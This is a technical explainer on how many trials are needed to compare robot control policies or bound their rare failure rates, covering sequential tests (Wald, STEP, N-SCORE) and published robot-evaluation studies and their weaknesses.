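A robot produces a result every few minutes, and an evaluator wants to use each one as it arrives. Abraham Wald published a test for this purpose in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The evaluator first chooses an acceptable failure rate q₀, an unacceptable failure rate q₁, the tolerated chance α of rejecting an acceptable policy, and the tolerated chance β of accepting an unacceptable one.

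The test tracks a single number, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under q₁ divided by their probability under q₀. It starts at 1 and changes after every trial:

- after a failure, multiply it by q₁/q₀;
- after a success, multiply it by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀);
- if it reaches (1 − β)/α or more, stop and reject the policy;
- if it falls to β/(1 − α) or less, stop and accept the policy;
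- otherwise, run another trial.

Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 0.1%, the unacceptable rate is 1%, and both error rates are 5%. The upper threshold is then 0.95/0.05 = 19 and the lower one is 1/19. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 10, while each success multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991.

If the first two trials both fail, the ratio goes from 1 to 10 to 100, and the evaluator rejects the policy. One failure is not enough, because 10 is below the threshold of 19. Two failures still lead to rejection if no more than 183 successes come before the second one. Acceptance takes much longer, since each success lowers the ratio by less than 1%. A policy that never fails needs 326 successes in a row, the smallest n for which 0.991^n (using the unrounded factor) is below 1/19. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to 580 successes.

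A test with a fixed number of trials and similar error rates would need 628 trials and would accept the policy if at most two failed. Wald's test needs about 250 trials on average when the true failure rate is 1%, and about 415 when it is 0.1%. Because a failure multiplies the ratio by 10, the ratio usually lands well past 19 when it crosses that threshold. As a result, the test wrongly rejects a policy with a 0.1% failure rate only about 2% of the time, slightly less often than planned.

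After 326 clean trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.9% on the policy's failure rate. Acceptance therefore rules out the unacceptable rate, but it doesn't prove that the policy fails in at most 0.1% of trials. A policy with a failure rate of 0.3%, three times the acceptable one, would pass about 73% of the time.

### Comparing two policies with STEP

Researchers often want to know whether a new policy is better than an old one, and they know neither policy's success rate. Snyder and colleagues designed STEP for this case in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* Its null hypothesis, the claim that the data must overturn, is that the new policy is no better than the old one:

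p₁ ≤ p₀,

where p₁ and p₀ are the true success rates of the new and old policies. The evaluator runs the policies in pairs of trials, one of each. All the information STEP needs is in three running counts, which are the successes of the old policy, the successes of the new one, and the number of pairs so far. Together these form the state of the test.

Before testing begins, the evaluator chooses α and a maximum number of pairs, N_max. A computer then sorts every possible state into three regions, in which the evaluator stops and concludes that the new policy is better, stops and concludes that it is worse, or continues testing. If the state is still in the third region after N_max pairs, the comparison ends without a decision.

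The program makes the stopping regions as large as it can without exceeding the allowed false positive rate. A false rejection of the null hypothesis is most likely when the two policies are equally good, so the program checks about 100 possible values of their shared success rate. For each value, it limits the chance of a false rejection during the first n pairs to α × n/N_max. With α at 5% and N_max at 50, the limit grows by 0.1 percentage points per pair.

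Because of that budget, the test cannot stop after two or three lucky trials. If both policies succeed half the time, the chance that only the new one succeeds in each of the first three pairs is 1.6% (0.25³), far above the 0.3% allowed by then. After four such pairs the chance is 0.39%, just under the 0.4% allowed.

Barnard's test is a standard way to compare two success rates from a fixed number of trials. When Snyder and colleagues ran it repeatedly as simulated results came in, its false positive rate exceeded the 5% limit, while STEP's stayed within it.

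In a comparison on physical robots, a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials at one stage of training and 92% of 50 at another. A replay of the results showed when each sequential test would have stopped. STEP needed 19 trials at each stage, so the other 31 were unnecessary. Planning for up to 500 trials instead of 50 would have raised this only to 23, so a much higher maximum adds few trials when the difference is large.

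The reported saving of up to 32% comes from simulation and is relative to other sequential tests. Snyder and colleagues compared two sizes of the Octo policy on three simulated tasks, with 500 trials per policy on each. STEP needed 392 trials per policy to reach a decision on all three, compared with 578 for an older method by Tze Leung Lai and 554 for a method that allows unlimited testing. Almost all of the saving came from a block-stacking task on which the policies succeeded in 0% and 3% of trials. On the other two simulated tasks and the towel task, Lai's method was as fast as STEP or slightly faster.

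The block-stacking result also applies to reliable policies, because the arithmetic is the same if success and failure are swapped. Distinguishing a policy that never fails from one that fails 3% of the time would also take about 225 trials of each at the 1% significance level used there. STEP was at its best in this kind of lopsided comparison, but 225 trials per policy is several times what most laboratories run.

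Small differences between mediocre policies also take many trials to detect. Octo put a carrot on a plate in 68% of 100 physical trials, and in 59% of another 100 in which distracting objects appeared more often. None of the sequential tests reached a decision. Snyder and colleagues calculated that even an ideal test, given the two rates in advance, would need about 500 trials per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

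### N-SCORE and evidence that grows by multiplication

STEP accepts only pass-or-fail results. To allow partial credit, such as the share of steps completed, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed N-SCORE for any score between 0 and 1. It tests whether the new policy has a higher average score. The evidence X starts at 1, and after each pair of trials it changes to

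X × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)),

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. The evaluator stops and declares the new policy better when X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false positive rate.

Here is a short invented run with ξ fixed at 0.5.

| Pair | New policy, r₁ | Old policy, r₀ | Multiplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
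| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.27 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.27 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.95 |

The new policy has averaged 0.83 and the old one 0.40, but the evidence is still far below the threshold of 20. If the same six pairs of scores kept repeating, the evidence would cross the threshold at pair 18.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe this kind of evidence as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the null hypothesis. If the new policy is no better, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the gambler cannot expect to make money under any stopping rule. If the gambler stopped at 20 units and reached that total more than 5% of the time, those wins alone would raise the average wealth above one unit, which is impossible. By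 the same argument, when the new policy is no better, the chance of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α. Statisticians call this result Ville's inequality, and they call a test anytime-valid if its guarantee holds no matter when the evaluator stops.

ξ affects only the test's speed. A larger ξ makes the evidence grow faster after wins but shrink more after losses. At 0.5, one complete win and one complete loss multiply the evidence by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, even though the two results cancel out. At 1, a single complete loss permanently reduces the evidence to zero. N-SCORE adjusts ξ after each pair, using a rough histogram of earlier scores to estimate which value would make the evidence grow fastest. An inaccurate histogram doesn't affect the false positive rate, as long as ξ is set before the next scores arrive.

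The 5% guarantee limits the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is true. Snyder and colleagues prove this, but they word their main theorem as a limit on the probability that the null hypothesis is true once the test has rejected it. The two probabilities can differ a lot. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 changes to a policy, of which 10 are real improvements, and detects 8 of those. With a 5% false positive rate, it will also declare about 4.5 of the 90 useless changes to be improvements, so about 36% of its announced improvements will be false.

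Allowing evaluators to stop at any time increases the number of trials needed. In simulated pass-or-fail comparisons, N-SCORE needed about 118 trials per policy on average, compared with 95 for STEP. The threshold of 1/α keeps the test's guarantee valid even if testing continues indefinitely, but few laboratories will test that long. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how committing to a maximum number of observations allows a lower threshold, though the guarantee may no longer hold if testing continues past that maximum.

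The guarantee also applies only to stopping or continuing the same experiment. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) cautions that Ville's inequality does not by itself justify changing the experiment partway through. Retraining one of the policies is such a change.

### How partial credit saves trials

Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to more than 4,500 hardware trials and 2,000 simulated ones from existing datasets, including a Toyota Research Institute study and the crowd-sourced benchmark RoboArena. The main savings figures come from the Toyota data. These trials compared a policy trained on a single task with one trained on many tasks and then adapted to that task. They covered five simulated tasks with 200 trials per policy and five physical tasks with 50. The table shows how many trials each method would have needed. If a method reached no decision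 on a task, the table counts all of that task's trials. WSR is an earlier betting method that also accepts any score between 0 and 1.

| Method | Simulated trials | Hardware trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, pass or fail | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, pass or fail | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |
| WSR, partial credit | 604 | 260 |

The reported savings of up to 70% over a fixed number of trials and up to 50% over STEP come from the simulated tasks. On hardware, N-SCORE with partial credit saved 43% and 24%. The saving over a fixed number also depends on the number chosen, and Snyder and colleagues call the 50 hardware trials per policy arbitrary.

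Most of N-SCORE's gain over STEP comes from using scores more detailed than pass or fail. With pass-or-fail results, N-SCORE was slightly slower than STEP. With partial credit, WSR did about as well as N-SCORE. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage on RoboArena's continuous scores, where it separated four policies in 1,419 trials, while WSR used 1,881 trials and could not separate two of them.

Partial credit helps because pass-or-fail scoring discards information. Suppose neither policy ever finishes a six-step task, but the old one usually completes two steps and the new one five. No number of pass-or-fail trials would distinguish them, but a few partial scores would.

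Partial scores also tend to vary less than pass-or-fail scores, which have the largest variance of any scores between 0 and 1 with the same average. The number of trials needed to detect a difference in average scores is roughly proportional to the variance of the scores divided by the square of the difference. A policy that succeeds half the time has pass-or-fail scores with a standard deviation of 0.5. If partial scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 and the same difference in averages, the comparison would need about a quarter as many trials.

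Even so, policies that perform similarly remain hard to separate. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends N-SCORE to rank several policies at once. Seven policies form 21 pairs, and the usual correction divides the permitted error among all of them. When a comparison is settled, AnyRank reassigns its share of the error to the comparisons still open. In one ranking of four policies, this cut the number of hardware trials by about half. With seven policies and 5,106 trials, AnyRank could place the two worst but could not separate the top five, whose average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.46.

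### What an average score hides

Sequential tests on partial credit compare average scores, which a rare disaster barely changes. In the Toyota data, each task had its own list of equally weighted steps. Suppose a new policy completes one extra step out of six in every tenth trial, but strikes a bystander once in 1,000 trials. The extra steps raise its average score by about 0.017. Even if every trial with an injury scores zero, the injuries lower the average by at most 0.001. N-SCORE would eventually rate the new policy as better, which is correct only in terms of average score.

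An evaluator could try to fix this by giving injuries more weight. If an injury counts as 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary failure, it must score 0, an ordinary failure 0.999 and a success 1, because N-SCORE needs scores between 0 and 1. A pair in which one policy succeeds and the other fails without injury then multiplies the evidence by at most 1.001. Even if the new policy won every pair this way, the evidence would take about 3,000 pairs to reach 20. The rule of three requires the same number of clean trials to bound a failure rate at one in 1,000, so weighting injuries this heavily removes the speed advantage of partial credit.

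A more practical approach is to use partial credit to choose between policies and to count severe failures separately, with an upper bound on their rate. But a comparison that stops early leaves few trials for estimating that bound. In the towel-folding test, stopping after 19 trials without an injury would give an upper bound on the injury rate of 14.6% at best, compared with 5.8% after all 50. On one simulated fruit-moving task, N-SCORE needed only 10 trials of each policy, enough for a bound of about 26%.

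### Early stopping and rare failures

No stopping rule can show that failures are rare without many trials. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence takes at least 299 trials without a failure. Wald's test takes 326 if there are no failures, but it also allows a policy to pass after a failure.

The table applies Wald's test to rarer failures. The acceptable rate is always a tenth of the unacceptable one, and both of the test's error rates are 5%. The third column shows how long, on average, a policy with the unacceptable rate takes to fail twice. Robot times are based on three minutes per trial, as before.

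| Unacceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed to accept | Average trials until the second failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 326 (16 hours) | 200 (10 hours) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,270 (7 days) | 2,000 (4 days) |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 32,700 (10 weeks) | 20,000 (6 weeks) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.3 million (19 years) | 2 million (11 years) |

Early stopping works well against policies that are much worse than the seller claims. A policy that fails in 30% of trials takes about seven trials on average to fail twice, so the buyer can reject it the same morning. For a policy that injures someone once in 10,000 attempts, like policy A in the earlier example, even rejection takes weeks and comes only after the injuries the test was meant to prevent.

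Comparing two policies on injuries alone is no faster. If a trial scores 0 when it causes an injury and 1 otherwise, nearly every pair of trials leaves N-SCORE's evidence unchanged. At the highest setting, ξ = 1, each injury by the worse policy doubles the evidence, so the evidence needs at least five injuries to pass 20. Policy A would need about 50,000 trials to cause five injuries, and policy B would have to run the same number.

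## Controlled comparisons of policies on real robots

A stopping rule helps only if both policies faced the same conditions. If the seller runs the old policy on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, and someone moves a camera in between, no statistical test can separate the effect of the policy from that of the camera. A controlled comparison gives every policy the same tasks, similar starting scenes and the same evaluators, in random order. Few published results come from such comparisons.

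### What published papers report

None of the 13 papers that Arkhangelskiy checked reports a confidence interval or a paired statistical test, although they cover some of the best-known learned policies. GR00T N1, a policy for humanoid robots, had 15 physical trials per task, three with each of five objects. Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels, had 20 trials per task, except for cooking shrimp, which had five.

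A larger sample shows similar results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) reviews 113 papers on multi-fingered robot hands. Of these, 89 report experiments on a physical robot, and 19 of the 89 do not state the number of trials. Among the 39 papers that give a count for each task or condition, the median is 15 trials and the most common number is 10.

Counts of severe events are even harder to find. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, examined nine groups of methods for transferring learned skills between robots. For seven, they could not find counts of safety stops, human interventions and recoveries in the papers or their public supplements. They chose the nine as examples, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

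These counts would be useful because evaluators can add up severe failures across tasks. RT-1, one of the policies on Arkhangelskiy's list, had about 3,000 trials in total. If a paper with that many trials stated that none ended in a collision, readers could bound the collision rate at about 0.1% for the mix of tasks and policies tested, which they can't do from a table of success rates.

### How many trials a fair comparison takes

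Suppose the old policy succeeds 60% of the time and the new one 70%. The evaluator wants a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the trials of the two policies are independent, the number needed for each is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the false positive rate and the 0.84 from the power. For 60% and 70%, the formula gives (1.322 + 0.565)²/0.01, or 356 trials per policy. At three minutes per trial, the whole comparison takes about 36 hours of robot time.

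With 20 trials of each policy, the test would detect this improvement only about 10% of the time. The worse policy would score higher than the better one about a fifth of the time.

| True success rates | Trials needed per policy |
|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 23 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 65% and 70% | 1,377 |
| 98% and 99% | about 2,300 |
| 99.8% and 99.9% | about 23,500 |
| 99.98% and 99.99% | about 235,000 |

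In the last three rows, one policy fails twice as often as the other. For rare failures, the formula then simplifies to about 23.5/q trials per policy, where q is the lower failure rate. Bounding a single policy's failure rate at q takes only 3/q trials if no trial fails. Showing that one policy fails half as often as another therefore takes many more trials than showing that a very safe policy meets a fixed limit.

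Evaluators can reduce the number of trials by starting both policies from the same scenes. Only the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails then carry information about which is better. McNemar's test uses just these pairs, and the number of pairs it needs is

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − Δ²)]² / Δ²,

where d is the share of pairs with different results and Δ is the difference in success rates. If the starting scene has no influence on the results, policies that succeed 60% and 70% of the time disagree in 46% of pairs. The test then needs 359 pairs, so pairing gains nothing. If some scenes defeat both policies and others defeat neither, the two might disagree in only 30% of pairs, and 234 pairs are enough. Abuelsamen recommends 57 pairs for detecting a 20-point difference, also assuming 30% disagreement, but notes that the literature does not report how often policies actually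 disagree.

### The Toyota Research Institute study

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on many tasks makes a robot better at each one. They trained a network, called a large behavior model, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks, then adapted copies of it to individual tasks. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design from scratch on one task each. Two-armed robots then ran 1,800 physical trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. The tasks ranged from putting a kiwi in the centre of a table to coring and slicing an apple.

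In each bundle of trials, every policy attempted the same starting scene once, in random order. Between trials, the evaluator restored the scene by matching the live camera image to a stored image laid over it. The evaluator did not know which policy was running.

Random order spreads gradual changes, such as fading daylight, across all the policies. Blinding matters because the evaluators decided when to stop a trial if the robot was making no progress, and someone who expected a policy to succeed might have given it more time. These precautions make the ranking fair, but the success rates may still differ in the buyer's warehouse.

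Across all tasks, the adapted networks succeeded more often than those trained from scratch, both on tasks in the general training data and on new ones. The results for individual tasks were less consistent. At placing the kiwi, the adapted network succeeded in 82% of trials and the single-task network in 44%. At turning a mug upright, the figures were 88% and 84%, a difference that would take about 1,180 trials per policy to detect.

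Success rates distinguished the two kinds of network on only two of the five new tasks, while partial credit for completed steps distinguished them on four. On the task of setting a breakfast table, a network adapted with 15% of the available demonstrations did better than one trained from scratch on all of them.

Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise" because they run too few trials. Their 50 trials per policy give 80% power only for gaps of about 27 points or more, such as 50% against 77%, and they acknowledge they may have missed small effects. They also compared particular trained networks. Because training is random, repeating it on the same data could produce a better or worse network, but they did not measure that variation because it would have been very expensive.

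Cost also kept them from repeating the physical trials after they found a software error that had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. They checked the error's effect in simulation instead. The effect was small under normal conditions, but the corrected model did better under changed ones.

### Why hard tasks suit rankings but not rare failures

Barreiros and colleagues made the tasks difficult, aiming for success rates of about 50%, although many ended up much higher or lower. Success rates near 50% are good for ranking policies because paired trials, one of each policy, more often give different results. If the results are independent, two policies that succeed 45% and 55% of the time differ in about half of all pairs, while policies that succeed 98% and 99% of the time differ in only about 3 pairs in 100.

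But the failure rate in such a test depends on how difficult the evaluators made it, so it is weak evidence of how often a policy will fail in use, and even weaker evidence of how often it will injure someone. The evaluators had instructions to end a trial if the robot behaved dangerously, but such a trial counts the same in a success rate as one in which the robot got stuck. A study designed for ranking could still provide some evidence about severe failures if it reported these stops separately.

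### Curves of time to success

Pass-or-fail scores also don't measure speed. A policy that moves an item in 5 seconds and one that takes 29 seconds both pass a test with a 30-second limit. In PhAIL, the bin-to-bin test described earlier, Arkhangelskiy therefore measured the time from each successful placement to the next. For each policy, the curve F(t) shows the share of placements completed within t seconds.

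If a run reached its time limit while the robot was still working on a placement, the calculation uses only the fact that the placement would have taken longer than the time observed. Hard failures include an item lost outside the workspace, an item still on the table at the end, and the placement during which the operator triggered a safety stop. Each counts as a placement that takes infinitely long, so the curve levels off below 100%, and the gap is the hard failure rate.

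People steered the arm in 396 of the dataset's 995 runs to provide a standard of comparison, and the four policies controlled it in the other 599. To compare two policies, Arkhangelskiy found the largest vertical gap between their curves (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance) for each object and averaged it over the four objects.

| Controller | Runs | Average time per placement | Placements within 30 seconds |
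|---|---|---|---|
| Person steering | 396 | 10.5 s | not given |
| GR00T N1.6 | 165 | 77 s | 51% |
| π0.5 | 165 | 78 s | 47% |
| ACT | 151 | 101 s | 44% |
| SmolVLA | 118 | 166 s | not given |

The averages cap each placement at 240 seconds and count each hard failure as 240 seconds. SmolVLA was clearly the worst. A log-rank test, a standard method for comparing survival times in medicine, also separated ACT from both GR00T and π0.5. Neither the log-rank test nor the distance between curves separated GR00T from π0.5.

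The ranking of the leading policies depended on the measure. GR00T completed the most placements within 30 seconds, and π0.5 was slightly ahead in speed relative to a person when each object counted equally. ACT was the most likely to beat a person on a single placement because it completed more of its placements very quickly, though it did worse on the rest.

### The claim of 30 times fewer trials

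Arkhangelskiy estimates that comparing curves takes 25 to 45 runs per policy and object, about 30 times fewer than the 600 to 1,500 needed to compare pass-or-fail results. Some reduction is plausible because curves use information that a time limit discards, but a factor of 30 is too high for two reasons.

The main problem is that the two figures refer to differences of different sizes. The pass-or-fail figure is for detecting a 5-point difference in success rates, whereas the curves of the three leading policies were 12 to 18 points apart at their widest, averaged over the objects. The number of trials needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a 15-point difference takes about one-ninth as many trials as detecting a 5-point difference, whichever test is used.

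The pass-or-fail figure also appears to be twice as high as it should be. Arkhangelskiy uses the matched-pairs formula above and assumes that the policies disagree in 10% to 25% of pairs, which gives 312 to 783 pairs, not 600 to 1,500. The higher numbers would be about right if they counted both policies' trials, but the 25 to 45 runs are for one policy only.

A fairer comparison uses the measured results at 30 seconds, 51% for GR00T and 44% for ACT. Detecting that difference would take about 800 independent placements per policy. In Arkhangelskiy's model, each run provides about as much information as two independent placements, so this amounts to roughly 100 runs per object. The curve comparison needed 25 runs per object for the same two policies, about a quarter as many.

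Even 25 runs may be too few. Arkhangelskiy estimated this number by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the recorded runs, which treats every chance difference between those runs as real. Under the same model, chance alone would put the curves of two identical policies with 35 runs per object about 15 points apart at their widest, on average. The 25-run estimate doesn't account for such gaps, although the significance test does.

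A difference between curves also doesn't measure severity. It may come entirely from speed. If it comes from hard failures, a battery dropped beside the bin affects the curve in the same way as an arm that the operator stopped just before it hit someone. SmolVLA lost a slightly smaller share of items outside the workspace than ACT, but it had far more safety stops. They occurred in 18.6% of SmolVLA's runs according to one tally in *PhAIL* and 12.2% according to another, compared with at most 2% for ACT. Arkhangelskiy recommends reporting these kinds of failure separately. Resolving the disagreement between the tallies would help a buyer concerned about safety more than a more sensitive test of the curves would.

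### Rankings from many sites

Testing in one laboratory covers only a narrow range of conditions. RoboArena spread its tests across seven academic institutions and let evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings. Each evaluator ran two unnamed policies one after the other in matching scenes. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that RoboArena's 612 comparisons produced rankings closer to an exhaustive reference ranking than conventional single-site testing did. Abuelsamen criticises RoboArena for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

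Nguyen and colleagues built a larger network and ran it for 41 days in September and October 2026. On its open track, evaluators at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, devised 5,699 tasks. They tried two of eight AI systems on each task without knowing which two. Five were vision-language-action policies and three were general-purpose AI models such as GPT-6 Astra. The evaluators recorded which system they preferred, how far each system got and how difficult the task seemed.

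A common way to turn preferences into a ranking is to give each system a rating and assume that the chance of preferring one system to another depends only on the difference between their ratings. Adding 100 points to every rating would not change the predictions, so preferences alone cannot show whether the systems are all good or all bad. For example, an evaluator might record a tie when both robots knock a glass off the table.

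The main ranking in *RoboColosseum* uses success instead of preference. It models the probability that a system succeeds at a task as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))),

where θ is the system's ability and β is the difficulty of the task, estimated from the results and the evaluators' difficulty scores. Nguyen and colleagues convert ability to a rating on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

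| Lower-rated system succeeds | System rated 400 points higher succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 99% | 99.9% |

The same lead can mean failing 91% of the time or 0.1% of the time, depending on the task. To turn a rating into a failure rate, the buyer would need to know how difficult the warehouse's tasks are on the same scale. The estimate for very easy tasks would also depend heavily on the formula, because the systems succeeded in only 31% of trials even on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty. On tasks rated 9 or 10, they succeeded in 0.4%. No system's success rate exceeded 13% in any of the six task categories.

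The ranking also needed many comparisons to stabilize. Random subsets of about 1,100 comparisons agreed with the full data on about 90% of pairs of systems, and reaching 95% took about 4,800. Prioritizing the most uncertain pairs reduced the number needed for 90% agreement to between 400 and 500. Nguyen and colleagues also randomly split the sites into two groups and ranked the systems separately in each. The two rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs for two types of robot, but on only 59% for the low-cost SO-101 arm, compared with the 50% expected from random rankings.

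A second track gave each vision-language-action policy 100 demonstrations of a task and then tested it in 25 trials. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked first of five policies on this track but last of the same five on the open track. The tracks used different tasks and policy versions, so a buyer should look for a ranking made under conditions close to the intended use.

The second track also shows that a success rate can hide a dangerous event. The evaluators stopped testing GR00T N1.7 on a microwave task after 9 trials for safety reasons and scored the other 16 as failures. Its success rate was 0%, the same as for stacking cups on that robot, where the evaluators ran all 25 trials. The results table marks the safety stop with a footnote, but anyone who used only the success rates would miss it.

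### The lowest failure rate each design could measure

The trial counts in these studies limit what they could have shown about rare failures, which they were not designed to measure. The table gives 95% upper bounds on the rate of a severe failure, such as an injury. The bounds hold if the evaluators would have recorded every such failure, none occurred, and the trials were independent. Each cell shows the number of trials followed by the bound.

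| Design | One policy, one task | One policy, several tasks | All policies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common practice | 10–20: 26–14% | varies | varies |
| Toyota study | 50: 5.8% | 400: 0.75% | 1,800: 0.17% |
| PhAIL | about 41: 7.0% | 165: 1.8% | 599: 0.50% |
| RoboArena | not given | not given | 1,224: 0.24% |
| RoboColosseum, second track | 25: 11.3% | not given | 2,460: 0.12% |
| RoboColosseum, open track | 1: 95% | about 1,425: 0.21% | 11,398: 0.026% |

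The Toyota study's 400 trials tested the general model before adaptation, on three tasks under several conditions. The PhAIL bounds are per run, and each run includes several placements. PhAIL's single-policy figures are for the two policies with the most runs. The open track's figure of 1,425 is an average over the eight systems, some of which used different trained versions on different robots.

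The bounds in the last column are the lowest, but they apply to a mixture of policies that no buyer would use. An overall injury rate of 0.026% on the open track could come from one system that injures someone in 0.21% of its trials while the other seven injure nobody. Even all the trials together are too few to rule out a policy like A in the earlier example, which injures someone once in 10,000 attempts. If all eight systems had that injury rate, the open track would still have had a 32% chance of ending without an injury.

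## How evaluators, resets and scoring change the result

The upper bounds for these studies assume that the evaluators recorded every severe failure and that the trials were independent. Both assumptions depend on the evaluators, who choose where each object goes, rebuild the scene after every trial, decide when to stop a robot that is making no progress, and record the outcome. Small mistakes in this work barely matter when failures are common, but they can outnumber the failures when failures are rare.

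### Who places the objects

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that lets researchers test their policies over the internet on ten robots. In the team's experience, the measured success rate of one policy on one task could change from 0% to 100% between runs, even with the same set of objects. To see how much the evaluators contributed to this variation, the team had three groups run tests on two tasks. The experienced evaluators had recorded the training demonstrations and tried to reproduce the same placements. The uninformed evaluators had only read the task instructions. The third group, the models' developers, tried to score as high as they could.

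Yakefu and colleagues got better results than the other evaluators. The uninformed evaluators' results were less stable because they did not know how widely to vary the positions and sometimes happened to choose ones where the policy did unusually well or badly. The experienced evaluators came closer to a fair result, though people find it hard to reproduce a distribution of positions from memory. The paper shows these differences only in a chart, and two tasks are too few to tell how large the effect usually is.

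In one study, researchers got good results by watching where the policy succeeded and moving the object towards those positions in later trials, while the placements still looked random. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time on the left half of a table and 30% on the right. With even placement it succeeds in 60% of trials, but an evaluator who uses the left half in eight trials out of ten will measure 78%. Running more trials with the same uneven placement makes the 78% figure more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 60%.

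Rare failures are even easier to lose this way. If the arm hits the rim of the bin only when the object lies in one awkward corner, an evaluator who stops placing the object there removes the failure from the record. The evaluator may do this without meaning to cheat, since a corner where the robot keeps getting stuck is also a nuisance to reset.

### Matching a reference image

Yakefu and colleagues responded by taking the placement decision away from the evaluator. They keep some of the recorded demonstrations out of the training data. The evaluator then arranges the scene to match the first image of one of these demonstrations, which is laid over the live camera picture as in the Toyota study. In their experience, this gives steadier results than even the experienced evaluators achieved, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how the training data was collected.

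Mistakes still happen with image matching. In the Toyota study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, evaluators sometimes put an object in the wrong place, used a similar but incorrect object, or left one out. The overlay also distorted tall objects because the software that adapted images from one robot station to another assumed everything lay flat on the table.

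*RoboChallenge* does not control lighting or slow camera drift. Yakefu and colleagues regard these as disturbances that a good policy should tolerate, and they cite a small check in which altering a camera image from a typical run hardly changed the models' outputs. This check is weak support, because the shirt-folding policy described earlier failed eight times in a row after its laboratory moved things around.

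The method's main drawback is its fixed set of scenes. Each task gets ten trials, so a test covers at most ten starting scenes. If a policy fails dangerously in 1% of scenes, a random set of ten has only a 10% chance of including one of them, and repeating the test on the same ten doesn't raise that chance. Developers could also tune their models to the reference scenes, which appear in the test videos that the service publishes. Yakefu and colleagues had not seen this happen. They also cannot check which model a user is running, because the model stays on the user's computer.

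*ArmnetBench v0.1* let its operators choose the placement and did not record the positions, so the published results cannot show whether a policy's failures cluster in one part of the workspace. While cleaning the data, the researchers removed 2 of the 2,520 trials because of incorrect resets. That is one trial in 1,260, a higher rate than that of the failures a safety claim would cover. Smaller reset errors could have gone unnoticed because the positions were not recorded.

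Camera condition also varied between policies. On one of the three robot stations, the front camera was misaligned for every policy except MolmoAct 2, and on another, one camera was slightly blurred for the same six policies. These faults could have lowered the other policies' scores, but MolmoAct 2 still came sixth of seven, so the faults do not explain its poor result. Each task ran on a single station, so the results do not show whether another station built to the same plan would produce the same success rates.

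### New scenes or more attempts

A test can also draw new scenes at random and record exactly how to rebuild them. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a common IKEA shelf unit. A program fills a grid of twelve compartments with a random mix of doors, drawers and empty spaces. Each arrangement is identified by a number, called a seed, that any laboratory can use to build the same shelf. Two mobile robots, Spot and Stretch 3, each in a different laboratory and country, opened doors and drawers in 568 trials.

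An average from such a test varies for two reasons. The robot may succeed or fail by chance in any given scene, and some scenes are harder than others. If the evaluator builds K scenes and makes J attempts at each task in them, the variance of the average success rate is

(σ² + B/J) / K,

where σ² is the variance of the true success rate between scenes and B is the chance variation within a scene. More attempts shrink only the second term. As J grows, the variance approaches σ²/K, and only new scenes can reduce it further.

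For example, suppose a robot has one task per scene and succeeds 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between scenes. Then σ² is 0.04 and B is 0.20. The standard error of the average is 7.5 points with 288 trials spread over 8 scenes, but 2.9 points with one trial in each of 288 scenes. Gläßer and colleagues had Stretch make 288 attempts at drawers in 8 scenes, presumably because rebuilding a shelf takes far longer than closing a drawer.

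The choice of scenes could reverse the robots' ranking. Spot opened drawers in 88% of attempts on average and Stretch in 64%, but Spot's rate was 65% in one small subset of scenes and Stretch's was 71% in another. Testing both robots in the same scenes removes much of this variation. With half of the scenes shared, the smallest gap the study could reliably detect fell from 23 to 18 percentage points for drawers and from 33 to 26 for doors.

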